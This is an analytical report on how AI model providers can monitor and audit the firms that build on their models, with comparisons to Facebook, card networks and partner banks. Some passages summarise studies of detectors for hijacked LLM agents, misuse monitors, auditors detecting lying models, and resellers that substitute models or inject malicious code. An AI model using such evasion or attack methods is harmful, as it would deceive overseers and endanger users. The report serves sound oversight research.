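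The safety version of Clio has found violations that were not apparent from any single conversation. In one case, many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each request looked harmless, but staff investigated, found a coordinated operation and removed the accounts. Clio also led them to several accounts that were reselling access to Claude without permission. Anthropic does not ban anyone based on Clio's output alone. Clio needs many similar conversations to form a group, so it is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

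Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81. At that price, the invented provider from earlier sections could summarise 1,000 conversations from each of its 10,000 deployers for about $4,900, slightly more than the $4,000 assumed earlier for one audit. The cost might be several times higher because API requests can be much longer than chats. Even so, the provider would learn which deployers appear to be ranking job applicants, including those whose attestations do not mention it, for the price of a few audits.

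The summaries can mislead. In a spring 2026 pilot, Anthropic let teams from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR design their own studies with Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) reports that the results depended on how researchers worded their questions, and that errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations. Some questions worked well on a public dataset but produced misleading categories on Claude traffic. A provider that uses such a tool to find hiring products should have authorised staff read a sample of the underlying requests. Anthropic says the pilot used no data from API customers, so its published results provide no evidence about deployers.

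### The dispute over privacy

Anthropic argues that summaries let it understand and police the use of its models without people reading millions of private conversations. It commissioned Imperial College London to audit the privacy of the 2026 pilot, and the testers could not reidentify any user.

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, dispute that Clio's privacy protections are enough. They attacked a local copy of Clio that held artificial medical chats. Knowing only a target's age, gender and one symptom, they extracted the medical history from up to 65% of the targeted chats, and almost none of the answers they were confident about were wrong. The share fell when the system analysed more conversations, but the automated privacy check missed major leaks. Anthropic acknowledged the risk, commented on the attack's feasibility and described planned protections. Annamalai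 and colleagues consider the protections insufficient without a mathematical guarantee.

*Urania* (2025) offers a privacy guarantee based on differential privacy, which limits how much adding or removing one record can change the probability of any output. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) points out that this guarantee covers only a single conversation, so a user who contributes many can still affect the results. The same applies to a deployer, which may contribute thousands.

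Extending the guarantee to whole deployers would protect them better, but a summary that reveals almost nothing about any one deployer cannot help a provider choose which to audit. A provider that uses summaries to choose audits has to protect privacy by limiting who sees them and how long it keeps them. It also has no reason to publish them, and publication is how the medical histories leaked.

### Eleven million bans

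Anthropic's Transparency Hub reports how many accounts the company bans. The table combines the figures that Anthropic published in February 2025, August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Appeals per 100 bans | Reversals per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
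| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6 |

Bans rose almost eightfold in the latest period, and reversals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic gives no breakdown by reason, so the increase could come from more misuse, more users or better detection. The grounds for a ban may also have widened. In August 2025 the Hub listed only violations of the Usage Policy, but since January 2026 it has also listed the terms of service and the policy on supported regions, so the total may include people who signed up from countries that Anthropic does not serve.

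Anthropic's reports to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children show how a new detection tool can change the number of reports a provider files. In August 2025 Anthropic described finding known abuse images by hash-matching. It has since added a classifier for images not yet in any database, which accounted for 2,018 of its 15,079 reports in early 2026. Without the classifier, the total would probably have been lower even if users had uploaded the same images.

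The ban figures cannot be used to calculate a detection rate for deployers, because they count accounts of all kinds, including free Claude chat accounts. One spammer may open thousands of accounts, while a deployer with a million end users may have only one. Even a detection rate for accounts is impossible to calculate, because nobody knows how many violators there were. The app stores' rejection totals have the same problem.

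The reversals don't give an error rate either. They amount to 0.4% of bans in early 2026, but more than 96% of those banned had not appealed. If the people who appealed were typical, about 10.6% of all bans, or 1.2 million, were mistaken. People with a good case are presumably more likely to appeal, so the true number of mistaken bans may lie between 42,000 and 1.2 million. This range assumes that reviewers decided the appeals correctly, and some appeals may concern bans from the previous period.

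Anthropic could narrow the range by re-examining a random sample of all bans, appealed or not. If 10% of bans were mistaken, a sample of 1,000 would estimate the error rate to within about two percentage points.

### Why most alerts can be false

When violations are rare, even a good detector can produce mostly false alerts. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested software that looks for AI agents under an attacker's control. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, meaning that it scored a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen non-attack about 88% of the time. With its threshold set to catch 80% of attacks, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2% of cases were attacks.

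The number of false alerts also depends on how closely the harmless cases resemble attacks. The detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless cases but 39% of those chosen to be hard to distinguish from attacks. Among deployers, a security firm that tests its clients' systems with permission would be a hard case.

Even a detector with a very low false-positive rate can be wrong about many of the items it flags when violations are rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) calculates that if 0.1% of items break a rule and the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, about half of its detections are false. Stricter thresholds also miss more violations. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), one monitor wrongly flagged only 1.3% of harmless records of AI activity, but it caught just 54% of the harmful ones. A language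 model wrote and labelled those records, so the monitor could perform quite differently on real traffic.

A detector that is too inaccurate for automatic bans can still be useful for choosing audits. At 12.2 false alerts for every true one, 7.6% of alerts are correct. If alerts about deployers were that accurate and 2% of all deployers were violators, auditing flagged deployers would find violators almost four times as often as auditing at random.

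### The missing sample

To find out what its monitoring misses, a provider has to examine some deployers that the monitoring did not flag. Suppose the invented provider's telemetry flags 400 of its 10,000 deployers, and staff confirm violations at 150 of them. The provider then draws 200 of the other 9,600 at random and finds three violators. That is 1.5%, which suggests that about 144 violators went unflagged. The telemetry's detection rate is therefore

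150 ÷ (150 + 144) = 51%

With only three violators found, the true detection rate could be between about 27% and 83%. For violations that appear in the traffic, the provider can review stored requests instead of doing full audits, which lets it check many more deployers. If it reviewed 2,000 unflagged deployers and found 30 violators, the range would narrow to between 42% and 61%. Only full audits can detect a violation such as missing human review, so the provider would have to accept the wider range for those.

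At Anthropic, Tamkin and colleagues took a random sample of Claude.ai conversations, had a Claude model rate how concerning each one was, and compared the ratings with the decisions of Anthropic's safety classifiers. The two broadly agreed across groups of conversations (a correlation of 0.71). But the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of conversations in a group about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. A missed conversation does not mean the user got a harmful answer, since Claude may have refused.

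The sample also included false alarms, such as combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons and requests for help with CVs. Classifiers may have flagged the CV requests because CVs contain so much personal information. A provider that put raw flags into its risk score might therefore rank hiring tools as top audit priorities for the wrong reason.

The comparison relied on one Claude model's ratings as the correct answer, and a provider would want people to check some of them. Once it knows how often the ratings are wrong, it can correct for the errors. If f is the share of harmless items that the model labels as violations, and r is the share of real violations that it catches, then

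true share of violations = (measured share − f) ÷ (r − f)

Suppose the model labels 0.2% of unflagged conversations as violations. If it wrongly labels 0.1% of the conversations that contain no violation and correctly labels 90% of those that do, the true share of violations is about 0.11%, little more than half the labeled share.

Random sampling of this kind can also be routine. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (2026) describes how Pinterest samples content from its platform every day with known probabilities and has a language model label it. This lets Pinterest estimate how much violating content its users see, not just how much it removes.

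### Traffic that the provider cannot read or attribute

A sample of stored traffic leaves out customers whose traffic the provider does not keep. Anthropic excludes trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements from Clio's safety runs. OpenAI still scans such customers' requests as they arrive, at least for its cybersecurity models, and can stop an answer or limit a customer who keeps triggering the checks. But if it keeps no copy, its staff cannot later check whether an alert was right. A provider could automatically rate a random sample of these requests and store only the ratings, if its contracts allowed that.

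Clio also covers only some of the API customers who buy directly from Anthropic. If a provider cannot read the traffic of deployers on cloud platforms, it has to rely on the cloud company's monitoring or on audits. It may not even have a full list of these deployers to sample from at random.

Intermediaries create a different problem because the provider may read every request without knowing who sent it. *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, reports that such services now need OpenAI's approval, and that OpenAI wants them to match its own safeguards, investigate possible violations and coordinate enforcement. Huxiu takes this to mean that a user banned from one service should not be able to move to another.

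Some intermediaries already pass user identifiers along. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* (2026) describes how a gateway's customers can send them to providers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. But two gateways may scramble the same email address differently, so the provider would see one person as two. Gateways would need a shared scheme for scrambling identifiers before a ban could follow a user between them. Such a ban would be even harder at a service like b.ai, a Chinese router with more than two million users that promotes blockchain logins and anonymous payment.

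### When resellers sell a different model

Unofficial resellers may not send the traffic to the provider at all. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 "shadow APIs", services that claim to offer models such as GPT-5 in places where the official provider does not sell them. Fifteen did not clearly disclose who ran them, and four have since closed. The researchers tested eight models on each of three popular services. They fingerprinted each of the 24 combinations by comparing its answers to a set of questions with those of known models.

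Huxiu correctly reports that identity checks failed in 45.83% of tests, but this means 11 of the 24 combinations, not 45.83% of resellers. Another three combinations gave answers that differed substantially from the official model's. When Zhang and colleagues tried the fingerprinting on six services they had set up themselves, it wrongly failed honest ones only 3% of the time, so chance errors are unlikely to explain most of the 11 failures.

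Fraud may not explain all of the failed fingerprint checks. Two services that claimed to sell GPT-5 gave answers resembling those of GLM-4, a small open model that costs much less to run. But in four other failures, the answers matched a larger or newer model from the same family, such as GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini, a substitution that a service trying to cheat customers would be unlikely to make. Zhang and colleagues say that a fingerprint is evidence of a model's identity but not proof, and they draw no conclusion about the other 14 services.

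Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through the official API and about 37% through the three resellers.

Another study, *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested whether resellers attack their own customers. Huxiu reports that the researchers bought access from 28 paid resellers and collected 400 free ones. Nine of the resellers inserted malicious code into answers, 17 tried to steal credentials planted as bait, and one stole cryptocurrency. The researchers did not choose the resellers at random, so these results don't show how common such attacks are among resellers generally.

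### What a tester can learn from outputs alone

Buying access, or opening a test account with a deployer, lets the provider see a product's inputs and outputs. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much auditors can learn from this kind of evidence. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors, gave them different amounts of access to the audited model, and set them three tasks.

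In one task, the auditor had to estimate how differently a simple classifier treated two groups of people. The classifier's outputs were nearly enough for this, and asking 100 questions instead of a few usually reduced the error much more than seeing inside the model did. A provider could probably test a hiring tool for bias in a similar way by submitting many CVs, although a real product is far more complicated than these classifiers.

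In another task, a dishonest developer sometimes gave the auditor the model's answer to a different question. An auditor that saw only yes-or-no answers did no better than chance at spotting this (an AUROC of 0.5), however many questions it asked. Access to the model's internal calculations raised the auditor's AUROC to roughly 0.7 on average.

The third task was to tell whether a language model was lying. Using only the conversation text, the auditor scored between 0.78 and 0.91, depending on the model. Access to the layer nearest the output improved detection considerably. But even with full access, the auditor averaged only 0.67 on kinds of lies it had not trained on.

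A provider has full access to its own model but not to the deployer's product, so the result about faked answers is the most worrying one for it. A deployer that recognises a test account could have a recruiter carefully review the tester's applications and let a script reject everybody else's, and no number of test applications would reveal this.

Unlike an ordinary customer, the provider can check its own traffic for evidence about a reseller. It could send the reseller a test message containing a distinctive phrase, then search its traffic for that phrase. If the phrase appears, the provider learns which account the reseller uses. If it never appears, a reseller that claims to sell the provider's model may be using a different one. This test works only where the provider can search the traffic, so it could miss a reseller that goes through a cloud platform.

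### Suspending the wrong deployer

Mistakenly suspending a deployer affects all of its users, rather than one person as with a chat account. If an organisation passes no user identifiers, OpenAI may temporarily cut off the whole organisation over suspicious cybersecurity activity. OpenAI acknowledges that these checks are still being calibrated and may flag legitimate security work. Its *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* tells users that an extra check does not by itself mean they broke a rule.

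OpenAI has a reasonable case for keeping the power to suspend a deployer's account. If it cannot tell the deployer's users apart, suspending the account may be the only way to stop a dangerous user. Deployers can largely avoid this risk by passing user identifiers to OpenAI, and the threat of suspension gives them a reason to do so. Under the process for biology and chemistry, they also get a warning and usually a week to act. OpenAI promises a remedy if a customer appeals successfully.

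Developers object to being penalized for what their users do. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Clearer Warning Messages When Requests Exceed the Scope of Information*, one developer complains that OpenAI cuts developers off without discussion over requests that its own models were willing to answer. This is one person's account, but the concern is plausible. A competitor could sign up for a product and deliberately send dangerous requests to get it suspended. Identifiers for individual users reduce this risk but create a smaller one, because OpenAI cannot currently unblock an identifier, even if it blocked the wrong person.

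Whether to suspend first and investigate later depends on how much harm a delay would do. Let C be the cost of wrongly suspending a deployer while staff investigate, and H the harm that a real violator would do in the same time. Immediate suspension is worthwhile if the probability of a violation is above

C ÷ (C + H)

Suppose that wrongly suspending a deployer for a week costs it and its users $12,000. If a hiring tool without human review does $3,000 of harm in a week, the provider should be at least 80% sure that the review is missing before suspending the tool. If a product may be helping someone build malware that would do $1 million of damage, a probability of just over 1% is enough. Only 7.6% of alerts from the detector described above were correct, so an alert would justify suspending the suspected malware product at once, but the provider should audit the hiring tool before deciding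 whether to suspend it.

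## Cases of companies policing the firms that build on them

Facebook, the payment card networks and the banks that work with financial-technology firms have each had to police many more firms than they could examine closely. Like a model provider, they can lose revenue when they cut one off. None of these cases is an experiment, and much of the public record comes from lawsuits and regulators' orders, which concentrate on failures.

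### Facebook's app investigation

Until 2014, apps on Facebook could collect data about their users' friends as well as the users themselves. About 270,000 people installed a personality quiz that gathered data on as many as 87 million people, and the quiz's developer passed the data to Cambridge Analytica, a British political consulting firm. When Facebook found out in 2015, it had both parties certify that they had deleted the data, but it did not verify this. In March 2018, a whistleblower and several newspapers reported that copies still existed.

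That month, Facebook promised to review every app that had access to large amounts of data before 2014. Archibong explains in *An Update on Our App Developer Investigation* how the company chose where to start. It first ranked apps by how many users they had and how much data they could access, which measures potential harm rather than the likelihood of a violation. Later it added signals of possible abuse. If an app raised concerns, investigators looked into the developer's background and analysed the app's activity on the platform. Facebook could then question the developer, inspect it or ban the app.

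By September 2019 the investigation had involved hundreds of people and covered millions of apps. Facebook had suspended tens of thousands of them, or about 69,000 according to court papers in Massachusetts. The suspended apps belonged to about 400 developers, an average of more than 170 each. Many were unlaunched test versions, and Facebook suspended many others because their developers did not answer its questions. According to the court papers, it had flagged about 10,000 for possible misuse of personal data. A provider that reports its own results should therefore count deployers rather than products, and list those that failed to reply separately from those that broke a rule.

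Suspending developers that do not reply can still be useful. Facebook banned the app myPersonality because its operators refused an audit and it had shared user data with researchers and companies under weak protections. A provider without a contractual right to audit can also threaten to ban developers that refuse one.

In 2026 the investigation became part of a trial in New Mexico. Hendrix (2026), in *Eight Years On, Cambridge Analytica Scandal Catches Up With Meta*, reports that a jury found 26 of 29 public statements by Facebook and its executives willfully deceptive. Nine concerned its response to the scandal. A judge then ordered Meta, Facebook's parent company, to pay $25 billion. The judge called the app investigation "willfully ineffective" and blamed pressure to cut costs, weak enforcement, poor investigative techniques and a wish to avoid setting a precedent for future investigations,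 according to Smalley (2026) in *Meta on the spot for $25 billion under New Mexico privacy ruling*.

The judge's criticism matches some of the testimony. A former employee described executives' anger over the cost and pressure to finish (Law360's *Post-Cambridge Analytica Investigation Unserious, Jury Told*), and an expert witness testified that Facebook had closed investigations of dubious developers without acting (Law360's *Facebook Third-Party Apps Took User Data, Jury Told*). Meta plans to appeal. The case concerned what Facebook told the public, so it does not show how many violators the investigation missed.

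The judge found that Facebook could not have investigated thoroughly in 2018 even if it had wanted to, largely because it had kept poor records and had not vetted developers when it gave them access. Sheryl Sandberg, its chief operating officer at the time, testified that she did not know whether Facebook had verified developers' identities between 2012 and 2018, or required them to say how they would use the data (Rijo (2026), in *Sandberg said 'I don't know' to 6 Facebook app-vetting gaps, video shows*). A provider can easily ask for this information when a deployer opens an account. Even the two-sentence product description that OpenAI briefly required in 2022 would give an auditor a claim to check.

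### Yearly certification and a faulty check

In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle a case brought on behalf of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and a new order took effect in April 2020. According to the FTC's *Preliminary Finding of Facts in Support of the Order to Show Cause*, under the order each outside app developer must certify every year that it follows all the platform's terms, and state its purpose for each type of data. If a developer does not certify, Facebook must cut off its access after a grace period of at most 30 days. Facebook must also monitor developers through manual reviews and automated scans, and carry out audits or other tests at least once every 12 months. The order ties safeguards to the amount and sensitivity of the data and the likelihood of misuse, but these provisions do not require random audits.

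Meta's *Data Use Checkup FAQ* describes the certification, in which an administrator confirms that the app uses each type of data as allowed and answers questions about how it handles the data. Meta does not ask for documents. If the answers show too much risk, the developer has 20 days to change its practices and answer again. It can resubmit without limit but must wait three days after every third attempt. If results came back at once, a dishonest developer could make about 20 attempts and learn which answers pass. The process at least identifies developers that have stopped paying attention, because Meta deactivates any app that misses the deadline.

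Another safeguard failed without any developer lying. After the scandal, Facebook promised to stop sending an app new private data about anyone who had not used it for 90 days. Its engineers wrote an automated check, which worked as follows:

1. An app asks for data using an access token, a digital key that belongs to one user.
2. The software checks whether that user has been active in the app within the past 90 days.
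3. If not, it refuses the request.

However, an app could also use one person's token to request a friend's data. Suppose Ann still played a game that Ben had quit. The game could use Ann's token to request Ben's birthday if he had shared it with both Ann and the game. The software checked whether Ann was active but not whether Ben was, so it released his data.

This went on from April 2018 until June 2020, when an engineer happened to notice the faulty code. The fault affected 17.4 million people. For most of them, apps requested only details that rarely change, such as a birthday or home town, but for 1.6 million, apps requested data such as photos or likes. About 1,300 apps received data this way between June 2019 and July 2020. Facebook had built the feature in a hurry, and one engineer wrote that the team had made two years' worth of changes in about three weeks. Facebook's representative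 testified that the engineers would not have known to test for this fault.

Reviewing a random sample of the data Facebook released could have revealed the problem even if no one had anticipated it. If one release in 10,000 was improper, a sample of 30,000 would have had a 95% chance of including at least one improper release. But the reviewers would have had to check whether the person described in the data still used the app, because rerunning the original check would have repeated the mistake.

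A model provider could easily make a similar error. If it terminates a deployer's account but the deployer continues through an intermediary, the provider will find a customer in good standing when it checks the account that sends the requests.

### The FTC's allegations and Meta's reply

The 2020 order also required outside assessments of Facebook's privacy programme. Facebook chose the consulting firm Protiviti to carry them out, with the approval of the FTC's staff. In its first report, on the six months to April 2021, Protiviti found that the main elements of the programme were in place but that substantial additional work was needed.

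In May 2023 the FTC used that report to argue for a stricter order. Its *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order* alleges that Meta failed to set up an effective privacy programme and misled users about the 90-day limit. It describes the problems with oversight of outside apps as particularly significant because they involved the same areas as the FTC's earlier case, although most of the details are blacked out in the public version. Among other changes, the FTC proposed barring Meta from releasing new products until the assessor confirmed that the programme had no material gaps.

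Meta (2024) replied that the FTC cannot rewrite a settlement without Meta's consent, that the assessment covered only the programme's first six months, and that the FTC had identified no actual harm to users. It also argued that the coding errors predated the order. The faulty 90-day check did predate the order, but it kept releasing data for seven weeks after the order took effect.

In mid-November 2026, Meta and the FTC were still disputing who has authority over their settlement. Meta's lawyer told a federal judge in Washington that the court, not the FTC, has exclusive jurisdiction (Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*). The assessment at the centre of the dispute is now more than five years old, so it is weak evidence of how well Meta oversees developers today.

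### How card networks police merchants

Visa, Mastercard and the other card networks require every merchant that accepts cards to follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard. The networks usually deal with merchants through the banks that process the merchants' payments. If a merchant breaks the rules, the network can fine the bank, which passes the fine on to the merchant under their contract. A model provider could similarly hold intermediaries responsible for the deployers they serve.

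How closely anyone examines a merchant depends mainly on its size. Visa uses four levels, and Mastercard's are similar.

| Level | Visa transactions a year | Usual yearly requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 6 million | Full assessment by an outside assessor or a qualified internal one |
| 2 | 1 million to 6 million | Self-assessment questionnaire |
| 3 | 20,000 to 1 million online | Self-assessment questionnaire |
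| 4 | Fewer than 20,000 online, or up to 1 million in total | Questionnaire, on terms that the merchant's bank sets |

Many merchants must also have an approved company scan their systems every quarter. A network can move a merchant to Level 1 after a data breach, much as Harrington's scheme moves violators into a target group. But most merchants are in Level 4, and for many of them the questionnaire is little more than self-attestation.

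Estimates of compliance depend heavily on when somebody checks. In the early 2010s, Visa used yearly assessments to count more than nine in ten of its largest American merchants as compliant. Verizon, which sells such assessments, has also checked organisations between them. In its *Payment Security Reports*, the share of these organisations with every required control in place fell from 55.4% in 2016 to 27.9% in 2019, then rose to 43.4% in 2020. Verizon's clients are not a random sample, and the company benefits if people think compliance is difficult.

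Full compliance is also a strict measure. Suppose a merchant needs 250 controls and each has a 99.5% chance of working on a given day, independently of the others. The chance that all 250 are working is 0.995²⁵⁰, or about 29%. A low rate of full compliance can therefore occur even if most merchants are careful and have only a single lapse, as well as when they are careless. A provider that audits deployers against a long checklist should report both how many deployers fail and how serious the failures are.

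In *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (2019), Rahaman, Wang and Yao tested a weaker check, commercial security scanning. They built a shopping website with deliberate security flaws and had six scanning services examine it. None fully followed the industry's scanning guidelines, and some certified the site while it still had major flaws. The researchers also scanned 1,203 real shopping sites and found at least one violation on 86% of them.

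Critics argue that certification offers little protection and mainly moves the cost of fraud onto merchants. The retailer Target passed its assessment in September 2013, and within weeks criminals began stealing data from about 40 million cards. A Visa executive said in 2009 that no breached company had yet been found compliant at the time of its breach, but this does not show that compliance prevents breaches, because investigators who look for a lapse after a breach will usually find one. Even the careful merchant in the example has a lapse about 71% of the time.

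Cisero's, a small restaurant in Utah, also challenged the fines its bank had passed on to it, arguing that two forensic investigations had found no proof that anyone stole card data from its systems.

None of this shows that the standard has failed, because breaches might have been more common without it. A fairer test would compare merchants just above and just below six million transactions, as Løyland and colleagues compared Norwegian taxpayers on either side of a risk-score cutoff.

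The card industry has also made some violations harder to commit. A merchant that sends customers to a payment company's page and never handles card numbers has fewer rules to follow and a shorter questionnaire to complete. A model provider could similarly offer deployers that build hiring tools a review screen that records which rankings a recruiter opened and changed. Deployers that used the screen would have less to attest to, and the provider could concentrate its audits on the others.

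### Banks and their technology partners

Many companies that offer bank accounts through an app have no banking licence. They run the product, while a partner bank holds the money and remains responsible for complying with banking law. In joint guidance issued in 2023, American regulators told banks to examine a partner before signing a contract and to monitor riskier relationships more closely, but left much of the method to the bank.

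Several banks took on partners faster than they could supervise them. In 2022 a federal regulator required Blue Ridge Bank, in Virginia, to confirm that the regulator did not object before adding new technology partners. It imposed a stricter order in 2024 because problems with the bank's anti-money-laundering controls remained. In June 2024 the Federal Reserve took action against Evolve Bank & Trust, in Arkansas, after examiners found that it had no effective system for managing partnership risks. Evolve also had to get approval before adding partners. These orders limit growth until supervision catches up. A model provider could adopt the same policy for high-risk uses by accepting no more hiring tools than it can audit at a useful rate.

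The worst failure involved Synapse, an intermediary that connected apps with Evolve and other banks. The banks held many customers' money in pooled accounts, while Synapse kept the ledger of how much belonged to each customer. Synapse filed for bankruptcy in April 2024, and the following month more than 100,000 people lost access to their money. The court-appointed trustee estimated that the banks held between $65 million and $96 million less than customers were owed. Federal deposit insurance did not cover the gap because it pays out only when a bank fails, and none of the banks had failed.

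Evolve and Synapse blamed each other for the missing money. In 2025 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau alleged that Synapse had failed to keep adequate records of where customers' money was and to make sure those records matched the banks'.

Auditing each app separately might not have revealed the problem. Suppose Synapse's ledger shows that customers are owed $10 million, and two banks hold $6 million and $3 million. Each bank's balance can match its own records, and each app can correctly report what its customers paid in. Only someone who adds the two balances and compares the total with the ledger will notice that $1 million is missing. In September 2024 the federal deposit insurer proposed that banks keep records of each customer's share, or have direct access to them, and reconcile them daily.

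A provider similarly depends on an intermediary's records when many deployers share one account. It could require the intermediary to label each request with the deployer's identity, then compare the number of labelled requests with its own count. A gap would mean that some requests were unlabelled. The totals would still match if the intermediary mislabelled requests, so the provider would also need to send test requests through a few deployers' products and check that they arrive with the right labels.

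### Revenue and enforcement

The Justice Department, acting for the FTC, described the conflict of interest in its 2019 complaint against Facebook. It alleged that Facebook enforced its rules inconsistently, and that the severity and speed of a developer's punishment depended partly on the developer's financial value to Facebook, for example through a commercial partnership. Facebook settled without admitting this, so no court tested the claim in that case.

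The 2020 order appears to address the problem, since its list of factors for enforcement does not include a developer's revenue. Facebook must base enforcement solely on the severity, nature and impact of a violation, the developer's malice or past violations, and the law.

The conflict is not equally strong in each case, because the harm falls on different people.

| Company doing the policing | What it earns from the firms it polices | Who bears the harm at first |
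|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Advertising and commercial partnerships | Users whose data an app misuses |
| Card networks | Fees on card payments | Cardholders and the banks that issued their cards |
| Partner banks | Deposits and fees | The apps' customers |
| Model provider | Charges for use of the model | People affected by the deployer's product |

Card networks have a commercial reason to enforce the security standard, because they need the business of the banks that issue cards, and those banks lose money to fraud. The networks can also protect the banks by making merchants pay, which the critics object to. Regulators supervise partner banks, but Evolve and Blue Ridge had added partners before the regulators issued their orders.

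A model provider's position is closer to Facebook's. Suppose a customer's hiring tool, which lacks the required human review, brings the provider $300,000 in profit a year and does $1 million of harm to job applicants. If the provider sees a 10% chance of a scandal that would cost it $500,000, its expected loss is only $50,000. The provider therefore profits by keeping the customer, even though the violation does more harm than good overall.

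A provider could reduce this conflict by hiding revenue from the staff who decide penalties. It could also compare the penalties large and small customers receive for similar violations, but this would be slow. The invented provider finds 48 violators a year if it selects all its audits by score. If half of them are large customers, and it terminates 50% of the large customers and 75% of the small ones, it would need more than two years of cases to have a good chance of distinguishing the gap from luck. An outside reviewer who read the files could notice favouritism sooner.

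### The case for independent auditors

An independent auditor does not lose a sale when a deployer fails an audit. Independent audits also make the provider's own statements easier to believe, which matters after a jury found many of Facebook's claims about its policing deceptive. But "independent" can mean several things, and Facebook's history shows how much the differences matter.

Under an earlier FTC order from 2012, Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC to assess its privacy programme. PwC's report on the two years to February 2017 found that the privacy controls were working effectively, even though Facebook had learned during that period that Cambridge Analytica had its users' data. Protiviti, whose appointment under the later order needed the FTC's approval, wrote a much more critical report on the first months of the programme under that order. This compares only two reports, written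 under different orders, but it is consistent with the Gujarat trial, in which auditors reported more honestly once the plants they audited no longer chose or paid them. An outside auditor of deployers would need to be independent of both the deployer and the provider, because the provider also profits when a large customer passes its audit.

One objection is that outsiders may misunderstand what they examine. The law firm Gibson Dunn worked on Facebook's app investigation and criticised the company's handling of data. A Meta vice president told the New Mexico jury that this criticism, and similar criticism from Sandberg, came from a lack of understanding (Law360's *Insider Critiques Of Meta Came From Ignorance, Jury Told*). The vice president had an interest in saying so, but the concern is reasonable for technical products. A provider could let its engineers correct factual errors in a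 report, as long as the auditor decides the final text and publishes any disagreement.

Meta also argues that the FTC's use of Protiviti's report will damage future enforcement. It says that every new programme has gaps, and that a regulator misuses an assessment by treating them as proof of failure. Doing so could make companies less open with their assessors. Deployers could also become less open with auditors if each weakness they admitted led to termination. But a provider should not promise that audit findings will never have consequences, because then a deliberate violator would have no reason to fear an audit.

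Confidentiality also complicates audits, because an auditor may need to see job applications or medical records that the deployer has promised to protect. Secrecy can also protect the company doing the policing. Facebook, for example, ran its app investigation through lawyers and claimed legal privilege when Massachusetts demanded the results. A provider that wants outside auditors to add credibility should decide before the work begins which results they may publish.

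Cost is probably the strongest objection to using outside auditors for every audit. If an outside audit costs twice as much as an internal one, the same budget buys half as many, so outside auditors have to find violations twice as often to deter equally well. A provider could instead use outside auditors only for the 40 random audits in its mixed programme. If those audits cost $8,000 each instead of $4,000, the total for all 200 audits would rise from $800,000 to $960,000. The outside firm should also draw the names, so that the provider cannot leave its biggest customers out.
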